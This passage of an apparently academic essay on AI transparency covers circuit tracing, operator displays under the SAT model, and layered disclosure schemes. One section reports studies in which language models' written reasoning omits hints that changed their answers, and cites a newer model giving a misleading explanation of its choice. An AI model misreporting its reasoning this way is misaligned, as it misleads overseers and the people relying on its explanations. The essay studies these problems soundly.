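Circuit tracing starts from a particular prompt instead of the weights as a whole. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons transforms the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers worked with a substitute:

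1. They trained a second network to imitate the outputs of the neuron blocks using "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For Haiku they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. They put this network in place of the neuron blocks, which gave them a "replacement model".
3. For one prompt, they added error terms to cover whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matched the original model's exactly.
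4. They drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. The strength of each link is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the weight between the two features.
5. They removed the least influential parts of the graph, and tested what remained by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also included a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Outsiders can now trace models with published weights in the same way, using a library that Anthropic (2025) released.

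The table shows how much the two studies covered.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test prompts on which the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original, without error terms | 50% |
| Completeness: share of the input to important nodes that came from features and not error terms, in one representative graph | 80% |
| Replacement score: share of the influence from prompt to output that ran through features alone, in the same graph | 61% |
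| Prompts for which tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight | About a quarter |

The replacement score is lower than completeness because the contributions of error terms compound along a path. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from features and 10% from error terms, completeness is 90% for a chain of any length, but after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence runs only through features.

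The method misses some computations entirely. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, they cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, but the graph did not show how it identified 1945 as the right answer. In a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of Haiku's refusal. The replacement model may also compute the right output differently from the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers.

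Newer work has reduced some of these gaps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now supports an extension by OpenMOSS that makes attention interpretable too. But gains in coverage can be small. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a method from November 2026, improved on a version that treats each layer separately by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness, averaged over 100 prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also shows that imitating the parts well does not ensure that the whole model stays close to the original. Features of this general type reproduced the neuron blocks' outputs about as well as some simplified sets of neurons did, but they made the whole model depart further from the original than any of those sets did.

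### How much of the algorithm circuit tracing reveals

A graph describes one response to one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the version of the replacement model with error terms behaves identically to the original only on the given input. Creel's objection about paths therefore applies, because an account of the Dallas and Austin example does not explain how Haiku answers geography questions in general. Ameisen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their graphs as only locally valid, though they want circuits that are valid across all prompts.

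Even the local account is incomplete, because it depends on error terms that nobody can interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier circuits, where removing the error terms severely disrupted the model. Circuit tracing is still more informative than LIME, because it proposes intermediate steps that researchers can test inside the original model. In Creel's terms, it gives partial functional transparency about one response, with some structural knowledge of the parts involved.

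Of the tasks Ameisen and colleagues studied, addition is the one they came closest to explaining completely. They examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that Haiku combines several rough methods. For 36 + 59, one group of features determines that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, another estimates that the total is around 92, and Haiku combines the two to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. When they did the same for the 9, it answered 91, although 6 and 6 would give a final digit of 2, so the explanation has gaps. Still, it covers a whole class of inputs, which brings it nearer to functional transparency than any single graph. The researchers could explain this much because they could check each feature against every sum. They had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples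 of text, and few of Haiku's other tasks allow such a complete check.

Automation makes it easier to study many prompts. Grouping and labelling the features in one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do this for about 3 to 61 cents per graph. They asked another model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and the automated method found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. They also labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, used a language model to select ten for human review, and found two of those interesting. Automated labelling lets researchers inspect thousands of paths, but someone still has to find the rule that the paths share.

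### What a log of one run leaves out

A log of a conversation with a language model might record the model's version, the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the random numbers it used to choose among likely words, and the output. Such a log provides a form of run transparency that the published weights cannot. If Anna's lender used a language model to summarise her bank statements, the log could show that the system had retrieved someone else's statements by mistake.

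The hardware can also affect a model's output. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and the tiny difference can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words comes next.

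Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include this text. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the text is not tied to the computation behind the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to check a simpler kind of statement. A model receives a question with some extra information and ends its answer by listing the information it relied on. The researchers then compare this list with what influenced the answer. The model may omit a real influence or claim a false one. If 10 out of 100 pieces of information had an influence, a model that always wrote "none" would be right 90% of the time. The study therefore uses a measure on which such a model scores 0.50, the same as one that answers at random.

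Engineers could also log every number the model computes. They would then have the step-by-step record that Humphreys imagined, but a large model performs billions of calculations for a single answer, and the engineers would still have to work out what rule, if any, connects them.

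## What an operator is shown while a system works

Someone who supervises a system while it works needs information before the next decision and may have only seconds to read it, whereas an engineer reads a log after a run to find out what went wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes the SAT model, a scheme for what to show on the supervisor's screen. Most of the team worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their "agents" are robots and programs that pursue goals with some independence, such as software that plans routes for unmanned vehicles.

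The model takes its structure from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which has three stages: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the stages with Endsley's example of a military pilot, who perceives three enemy aircraft flying close together, comprehends from their position what they are trying to do, and projects whether they will attack.

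The SAT model has a level to support each stage:

- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

Endsley's stages describe what a person knows, while the SAT levels describe the information available to that person. An operator who never looks at a level 3 display gains no awareness from it.

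### One recommendation at three levels

Chen and colleagues apply the model to a planned interface that would let one operator supervise many unmanned vehicles. The operator picks a standard manoeuvre, and the software works out which vehicles to send and by what route. The table shows an invented recommendation of this type for a base with three drones.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
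| 1 | The goal is to find a boat reported near the northern shore. The plan is to send drone B around the eastern side of the base and keep drone C over the harbour. B has 70% of its fuel and C has 55%. |
| 2 | Drone A is closer to the boat (4 minutes away, against 9 for B), but it has no infrared camera and there is fog. A no-fly zone blocks B's direct route. C stays because no other drone can cover the harbour. |
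| 3 | B should arrive in 9 minutes and has an 80% chance of finding the boat. It should return with 25% of its fuel, and must refuel at 20%. The weather report is three hours old, so the fog may be thicker than expected. |

With level 1 alone, the operator can check that the agent has the right goal, but may not know why it passed over the nearest drone. Level 2 gives the reason, so the operator can check whether it still holds. If a patrol has just radioed that the fog has lifted, the reason for rejecting drone A no longer applies. Level 3 helps the operator judge whether a five-point fuel margin is enough when the weather report is old.

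Much of this information can appear as graphics instead of text. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and faded if the vehicle is poorly equipped for the task. An operator who saw a large, faded icon would know at a glance that the vehicle could arrive soon but was unsuitable. Another design shows fuel as a row of blocks, which turn red if a plan would use the reserve.

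The boundaries between the levels are not always clear. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Researchers have also built level 3 in different ways. Some added only statements of uncertainty, while others added forecasts first and uncertainty later. Two experiments on "level 3" may therefore test the effects of different information.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 paper by Chen and five colleagues, revised the model to make transparency two-way. The agent also receives information about the human, and the human can correct the agent. In the example, the operator could tell the planner to ignore the fog, and the planner could show that it now treats the sky as clear.

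### Separate levels, cumulative experiments

Endsley's stages build on each other, because nobody can project the course of a situation without first perceiving and comprehending it. Chen and colleagues say that their levels need not work this way. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3) to make a good decision. The 2018 revision describes the three levels as "independent".

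The SAT levels are therefore kinds of information rather than grades. They are independent, so a display can show any one level, any two, or all three, which gives seven possible combinations. A display with all three levels shows the most, but one with levels 1 and 2 is neither more nor less transparent than one with levels 1 and 3.

Experimenters have nevertheless treated the levels as cumulative. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies, eight of them based on the SAT model. All 17 compared less information with more, adding each new type to what was already on the screen. This design can show whether forecasts help people who already have the agent's reasons, but not whether a hurried operator does better with forecasts but no reasons. Chen and colleagues used the hurried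 operator's case to explain why the levels are separate.

### Grading the display instead of the machine

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well the interface helps an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The definition does not require the agent to work in any particular way internally.

If the drone planner is a neural network with a billion weights, it reaches no level on the nested scale of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Its developers could still offer information at all three SAT levels by building a screen that shows the goal, reasons produced by a post-hoc method, and a forecast from a flight simulator. Conversely, a decision tree with seven questions is simulatable, but if its screen shows only "send drone B", the operator gets just level 1 information.

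Both schemes are right about these systems. An engineer certifying the planner needs to know what is inside it, but an operator with nine minutes to find a boat could not use that knowledge even if it were available.

### Whether reasons help people judge advice

Chen and colleagues expect operators to trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable, so more transparency should not always increase trust. They call for calibrated trust, in which people accept the agent's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An experiment that tests calibration therefore has to include bad advice and count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they overrule correct advice.

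Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that offered two plans and recommended one. Participants weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and also received intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant. There were three versions of the display:

1. The basic plan.
2. The plan with the agent's reasons, given in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered.
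3. The plan, the reasons, and a statement of what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted good recommendations 76% of the time when they saw the basic plan and 87% when they also saw the reasons for it. Adding the uncertainty raised the figure to 89%, but this further increase was not reliable. Participants' response times and reported workload did not change with the display.

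Forecasts helped more in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which the 2018 revision describes. Participants watched for threats in a simulated landscape while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each person used four displays: level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with the third display than with the second. They also trusted the robot most with the third display. Adding uncertainty information brought no further gain, and workload was the same with all four displays. The improvements were modest, since the choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot.

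### RoboLeader and complacency

Operators who rely on an agent can become complacent and accept its suggestions without checking them. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments that tested whether seeing the agent's reasons prevents this. Each had 60 participants, mostly young adults recruited through a university, who guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated city. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander.

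An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 changes of route over three missions. Twelve were right and six were wrong, and messages from the commander gave participants the information they needed to tell which. For example, RoboLeader might recommend avoiding a street because of fog after the commander had reported that the fog was gone.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. The second also saw the reason, such as "dense fog". The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. These conditions do not match SAT levels 1, 2 and 3, because the third condition adds detail to the reasoning, which is level 2, and none includes a forecast, which level 3 requires.

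In the first experiment, participants' maps showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, the maps also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed them.

| Average per participant | No reason | Reason | Reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
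| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the agent's reasons. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group that saw no reasons. Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues think participants deferred to the agent because they could not tell what a four-hour-old report implied. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how participants interpreted the age.

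In the second experiment, the reasons had no reliable effect on either type of error. Participants who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions on average in the first experiment but only 1.00 in the second, although RoboLeader gave both groups equally little explanation. The fuller map in the second experiment seems to have protected people from bad advice about as well as an explanation did. This comparison is less secure than those within each experiment, because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants separately.

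With the fuller map, people who were given no reasons also rejected more good suggestions, 3.75 in the second experiment compared with 0.85 in the first, perhaps because they could now see hazards on the route RoboLeader recommended. Their total score fell slightly, from 14.1 to 13.2. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have scored 12. Counting only wrong acceptances would make the second group look far better than the first, when it was more suspicious of all advice, good and bad.

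Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well they used the agent. In the first experiment, the group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust score, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age of the information gave it 61.6. Higher trust after information is added to a display is therefore weak evidence that the display works, and may even be a warning sign.

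### What the wider evidence supports

In their 2018 revision of the SAT model, its developers review three of their own projects, including RoboLeader, and conclude that the model remains effective for shared understanding and for calibrating trust. Bhaskara, who reviewed five studies for Australia's defence department, found the evidence less clear-cut. Showing the system's reasons generally improved people's decisions, but the most detailed display did not always produce the best result.

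Results also conflicted between studies. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in work by Selkowitz and colleagues, adding reasons to the display raised trust but adding uncertainty did not. Showing uncertainty made the interface seem easier to use in Mercado's experiment and harder in another.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is broader, and suggests that the effect depends on the operator's job.

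| Operator's job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | No change | Mostly better decisions; mixed response times |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Unchanged or better | Mostly lower; higher in one study | Mostly better; worse in one experiment |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured in one study, with no effect |

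Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators show how much display design matters. In the first two, the screens showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it was controlling. Operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload, but their awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the system also gave the reasons for equipment failures. In the third, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens. Operators noticed fewer irregularities with those screens than without them.

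Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights drew attention away from an unusual apartment. If so, the same information could help or hinder depending on where it appears, and the SAT levels do not cover placement.

The review concludes that transparency is promising for the first two jobs and does not seem to add workload, but its evidence is limited. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176, and the studies reported their results too unevenly for the reviewers to combine the numbers. The reviewers found no study in which transparency made people worse at judging proposals, but they excluded technical reports, which is how Wright and colleagues published their results. In Wright's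 first experiment, the extra detail made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

The evidence therefore best supports the claim that people who must accept or reject an agent's advice usually decide better if they can see its reasons, but it does not support the broader claim that each further level of transparency brings a further gain.

### The three levels for a language-model agent

Developers now build agents from language models, which plan a task, use other software to carry it out, and write out their reasoning along the way. The SAT model's three questions apply to them with little change. Suppose Anna's lender uses such an agent to prepare loan decisions for a loan officer:

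- **Level 1:** the agent has read Anna's bank statements and will request her credit score next.
- **Level 2:** it has marked the application for closer review because her income fell in March.
- **Level 3:** it expects to recommend a smaller loan, and estimates a 90% chance that she could repay it.

The task becomes harder when several agents share the work. One might read the statements, another calculate what Anna can afford, and a third write the recommendation. If the first agent mistakes a refund for salary, the third may give a clear and sensible reason for a recommendation that is based on that mistake. A screen that shows only the last agent's reasoning would hide the step the officer most needs to check.

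Showing the loan officer everything would not solve the problem either. Three agents with three levels each would give the officer nine items to read at every step, and Wright's first experiment suggests that even one extra detail can make decisions worse. The system's builders need the full record to find out which agent made the mistake, but the officer might do better with the recommendation, the figures it depends on, and a link from each figure to the bank statement it came from.

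### When the displayed reason is not the real one

The experiments tested what happens when operators see an agent's reasons, but not what happens when those reasons are false. RoboLeader's information could be out of date, but when it gave fog as its reason, the participant's own map showed a hazard there.

A conventional route planner can report its reasons reliably because it computes with explicit constraints. If the planner's output lists a no-fly zone as the reason it ruled out the direct route, an engineer can delete the zone, rerun the planner and see whether the route changes. A language model's written reasoning, however, may not reflect what produced its answer.

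*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

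An officer reading such reasoning would see a detailed argument for the answer but usually no sign of what had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but GPT-5.2's misleading explanation of its choice in the car dilemma shows that at least one newer model still has the problem.

The test may also understate how informative written reasoning is for tasks such as long calculations, because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model may need its written steps to reach the result, so those steps help produce the answer. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about how an agent added up Anna's income than about why it judged her application unfavourably.

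These findings affect the three SAT levels differently. At level 1, ordinary software can record which files an agent opened and which messages it sent, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own account. The lender can check level 3 later by seeing whether borrowers repay about nine in ten of the loans to which the agent gave a 90% chance of repayment. Level 2 has no such record. The lender can test individual reasons by changing the facts, such as removing the fall in income to see whether the agent still marks the application, but each test covers only one reason in one case.

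IEEE 7001 deals with the problem by counting only honest information as transparency. The SAT definition has no such explicit condition. Its defenders could reply that a screen showing a false reason does not reach level 2, because a false reason does not help anyone comprehend the agent's reasoning. That reading is sensible, but it means nobody can tell from a system's screen alone whether it has reached level 2. To claim level 2 for a language-model agent, and not just that its screen displays reasons, a developer would have to show how often those reasons match what drove the agent's decisions.

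## Layers beyond the model, from data to society

An operator's screen informs only the operator. Suppose Anna goes to an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse enters her age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and main symptom, and a triage program suggests an urgency from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse sees the suggestion and can change it. Anna sees only that other patients go in before her, and the health authority sees nothing unless it asks. (The hospital, the program and all figures about them are invented.)

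Anna might want to know what happens to her readings afterwards, and the authority might want to know whether the program underrates some groups of patients. Both questions go beyond how the model calculates and what the nurse's screen shows. Several schemes cover such questions by dividing transparency into layers, but the boundaries between the layers differ from scheme to scheme.

### Algorithm, interaction and society

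In *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023) argue that AI research often limits transparency to the algorithm and leaves out the user and society at large. They propose three levels:

- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the AI system itself, including the methods of explainable AI, the field that tries to account for what models do. (Lipton used the term more narrowly, for the training procedure.)
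- **Interaction transparency** concerns what happens between the system and its user.
- **Social transparency** concerns society at large, including people who never use the system.

These levels are layers because none ranks above another. They are also not nested, even though society includes the users. For example, a newspaper reader may know that a hospital uses a triage program, and why, without knowing how the program works.

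Each level requires different evidence. For algorithmic transparency, an engineer should be able to show how Anna's readings led to an urgency of 3, and confirm this by changing a reading and rerunning the program. For interaction transparency, the hospital could give nurses twenty test cases, including some of a type the program was not built for, and count how often they notice that they should ignore the suggestion. For social transparency, an outsider, such as a patients' group, must be able to find out that the hospital uses the program, who is responsible for it and which patients its mistakes affect most.

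Haresamudram (2025) divides interaction transparency into informational and behavioural types in *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens*, a doctoral thesis on humanlike technology. Informational transparency is what a system tells its user directly, as on the displays that follow the SAT model. Behavioural transparency comes from a design that lets people anticipate what the system will do or what they can do with it. Haresamudram's example is a chatbot with buttons that show users their options at each step, so the chatbot doesn't have to explain them. On the nurse's screen, buttons marked "accept", "raise" and "lower" would make it obvious that the nurse may overrule the program.

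Behavioural transparency can also mislead. People find humanlike machines easier to predict, but may assume the machines have human abilities that they lack, and Haresamudram warns that companies could exploit this to seem transparent. If the triage program wrote in fluent, sympathetic sentences, a nurse might assume it had factored in how pale Anna looks, although it has only five inputs. A hospital therefore needs to test whether nurses' expectations of the program are correct, rather than only ask whether they find it easy to understand.

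Both "social transparency" and "interaction transparency" had earlier meanings. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2012 scheme by Stuart and colleagues in which social transparency covers who is exchanging information, what has happened to the information, and whether others can observe what people do in the exchange. They called the last of these interaction transparency. The hospital would have interaction transparency in this sense if staff could see that a colleague had changed Anna's urgency from 3 to 2, even if nobody knew anything about the program.

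### Why the algorithm is not enough

Two of the three authors, Larsson and Heintz, had already argued for a broader concept in 2020. They pointed to a report for the European Parliament on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to address, only one of which is the algorithm. The others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. The term "algorithmic transparency" is misleading if most of what people ask for under it is not about algorithms.

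Medical models give another reason to look beyond the algorithm. Someone could follow every step of the pneumonia model Lipton discussed without learning that it rated asthma patients as low risk because of the care they had received.

Some problems also become visible only across many decisions. Larsson and Heintz note that personalised outcomes make it hard for supervisory agencies to detect discrimination. Suppose that among patients having a heart attack, the triage program gives an urgency of 4 or 5 to 12 of every 100 women but only 5 of every 100 men. Each of these patients sees one low rating, which could be an ordinary mistake, and a nurse may meet only a few such cases a year. Even an accurate explanation of Anna's own rating would not show that women's ratings are wrong more than twice as often as men's. To make that difference visible, someone has to collect the results and publish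 them by sex.

### What the four facets change

The same three researchers and four colleagues divided the subject differently in a book chapter from the same year, *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, which distinguishes explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023).

Explanation covers the methods of explainable AI. Mediation is how information reaches people, through words, pictures, symbols and interfaces. The chapter treats mediation separately because accurate information can still fail to inform. It cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice problems with the models. It also draws on Tim Miller's finding that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another and expect one or two causes in reply. Anna would ask why she got a 3 instead of a 2,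 which a chart of how much each of her readings mattered does not directly answer.

Literacy is the audience's ability to use the information. Larsson and colleagues agree that education can empower people, but they warn that a policy based on literacy may shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individuals. A patient with chest pain, for example, cannot do that work.

The fourth facet concerns the law, which has to weigh transparency against trade secrets, privacy and the risk that people will game the system. One compromise, as in the Austrian credit case, is to let an authority inspect the system in confidence, but its value depends on how many staff the authority has. According to the chapter, the draft of the EU's AI Act would have let authorities see the source code of high-risk systems, but it planned for only 1 to 25 extra full-time staff in each member state.

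The facets roughly match the levels. Explanation corresponds to the algorithmic level, mediation and literacy share the interaction level, and the legal trade-off covers part of the social level. But the levels indicate where to look for transparency, while the facets identify what limits it. Suppose nurses keep misreading the triage program's suggestions. Using the three levels, the hospital could only classify this as an interaction problem. Using the facets, it would also have to ask whether the screen is badly worded or the nurses need training, and the answer would affect how it spends its money.

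The facets also make explicit that more transparency is not always better. The abstract of *Three Levels* presents all three levels as necessary for trust, whereas in the chapter some secrecy is legitimate. But the facets cover the program's wider effects less fully. Whether the program changes nurses' work is clearly a question for the social level, but it does not fit under explanation, presentation of information, skills or legal trade-offs.

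### Data, systems and outputs

Mei and colleagues, who include Lipton, sort research on transparency by the part of the machine-learning process that it concerns.

**Data** covers both the data used to train a model and the data users provide when they use it. For training data, the paper distinguishes record transparency from use transparency. Record transparency is a description of the dataset with enough context for developers to use it properly, while use transparency is a statement of the purposes it suits. A "datasheet" that accompanies the dataset can provide both. The triage program's datasheet might state that the 400,000 training records come from adults at three city hospitals and are unsuitable for a program that assesses children.

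The **systems** layer covers developers' statements about what a system can and cannot do, explainable AI methods, and explanations a model writes in ordinary language.

**Outputs** covers evidence that a system performs as its developers say and treats groups fairly. The paper uses three computing terms here. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same set-up, replicable if a different team gets it with the same set-up, and reproducible if a different team gets it with a different set-up.

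The name "outputs" can confuse readers, because an explanation of a single output, such as why Anna got a 3, belongs under systems. An example that belongs under outputs is a second hospital's finding that the program is equally accurate there.

### Conflicting aims

Mei and colleagues find that people who call for transparency want different things from it, and that no method can satisfy all of them. Developers want to find faults, while owners of data want to protect trade secrets. Regulators want to check that predictions are fair, and users want to decide whether to trust the system. Organisations that deploy a system may want to influence what users do or get them to use it more. Owners, developers and deployers have an advantage over ordinary users because they choose what to disclose.

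In the emergency department, managers might want nurses to accept more of the program's suggestions so that queues move faster, while nurses want to know when to refuse. The message "based on 400,000 patients" would serve the managers' aim but not help the nurses with theirs. If acceptance then rose from 70% to 90%, the managers could call the message a success even if every additional suggestion the nurses accepted was wrong. To detect this, someone would have to count good and bad suggestions separately, as in the RoboLeader experiments.

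More disclosure does not necessarily resolve the conflict. Mei and colleagues list deception and information overload among the things organisations do in the name of transparency, and overload can be unintentional. A list of the model's training settings would be useful to an engineer at another hospital, but a nurse who received it instead of a list of the program's known weaknesses would only lose time. Patients' approval is also weak evidence, because people tend to judge a decision as fair when it benefits them, and those whom the program sends straight to a doctor are unlikely to complain.

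The paper's ideal is that information should be user-appropriate (the recipient can understand it), user-centred (it helps explain behaviour that users see when they use the system) and honest (it is true, as complete as necessary, and not meant to deceive). This favours users, which is reasonable given how little power they have, but the conflict remains because regulators still need error rates that tell an individual user little.

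### An inventory of what to disclose

The most detailed division is in the international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, published in November 2025. It sorts items of information into four levels. The table gives examples and applies them to the triage program.

| Level | Examples of items | For the triage program |
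|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | How it affects nurses' work; how much energy it uses |
| System | Intended purposes, precluded uses, risk management, logging, comparison with alternatives | Not for children; accuracy compared with nurses working alone |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, procedure for building the model, computing costs | Boosted decision trees with five inputs |
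| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | 400,000 visits to three city hospitals, with few rural patients |

The standard defines a system as transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it. In a later passage, appropriate information "is made available" to relevant stakeholders instead. If the hospital put a document on its website and told no one, the information would be available, but nurses and patients would not have received it. Neither wording requires anyone to understand the information, though ISO/IEC gives better understanding as a purpose of transparency. A triage program that no one can simulate could therefore be transparent under this definition if stakeholders received relevant information about it.

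ISO/IEC 12792 is an inventory and does not rank systems, unlike IEEE 7001, which sets grades for each audience. The four levels in ISO/IEC 12792 are complementary layers. The standard also uses "level" to mean an amount when it advises organisations to weigh costs and benefits to choose "the appropriate level of transparency", but it offers no scale for measuring it.

Counting the disclosed items would not provide one, because many items do not apply to every system. An item about varieties of language may be irrelevant to a program that reads X-rays, and an item that compares the system with alternatives may not apply to a new type of system. Other items apply but should stay private, such as source code owned by another company, or pay figures that would reveal what individual data labellers earned. Suppose one hospital program discloses 30 of 40 applicable items and another discloses 36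 of 60. The second discloses more items, but the first discloses a larger share (75% against 60%). Either figure would also change if the standard had split one item into two.

The division helps when a system is built from other companies' parts. Suppose the vendor of the triage program adds a general-purpose language model to read nurses' notes. The vendor can refer to the model developer's existing documentation and write its own account of the triage system as a whole. ISO/IEC allows the vendor to leave out the developer's advice on uses unrelated to the new system, but a warning against medical use would have to stay in because it is relevant.

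### One triage system under three divisions

The next table places eight facts about the triage program in each division. Some placements are judgement calls because the categories are broad.

| Fact | Three levels | Mei and colleagues | ISO/IEC 12792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it calculates an urgency | Algorithmic | Systems | Model |
| Which hospitals supplied the training records | Algorithmic | Data | Dataset |
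| How long it stores Anna's readings | Interaction or social | Data | System |
| That it is unsuitable for children | Interaction | Systems | System |
| How often it underrates women and men | Social | Outputs | Model or system |
| Who at the hospital may switch it off | Social | Outside the division | System |
| How much energy it uses | Social, if anywhere | No place | Context |
| Buttons that show the nurse can overrule it | Interaction | No place | No place |

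The calculation is the only fact that all three classifications put in the same place, the part closest to the model's internal workings, although they give that part different names.

The classifications differ most in where they place facts about data. The three levels have no separate place for data, so the origin of the training records has to go with the algorithm. The other two divisions both place the training records under data, but they differ on Anna's readings. Mei and colleagues group everything that concerns data, whether the developer used it for training or a patient supplied it during use. ISO/IEC 12792 reserves its dataset level for datasets that can be documented on their own and reused in other systems, and puts data that a working system collects, such as Anna's readings, under the system.

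The meaning of "system" also varies. Mei and colleagues use it to cover both the calculation and the warning about children, whereas ISO/IEC 12792 assigns the calculation to the model. A vendor that promised "full transparency about the system" would have to explain the calculation under the first definition but not the second. A hospital's contract should therefore list the facts the vendor must disclose instead of naming a layer.

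Two of the eight facts have a clear place in only one division. Only ISO/IEC 12792 has a separate section for environmental effects. The buttons belong only to interaction transparency, because they are part of the design rather than information about it. The vendor could describe them in its documentation under "human factors", one of the standard's system-level items, but a nurse benefits from the buttons without reading the description. None of the eight facts has a place only in the division into data, systems and outputs.

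### Does social transparency just mean governance?

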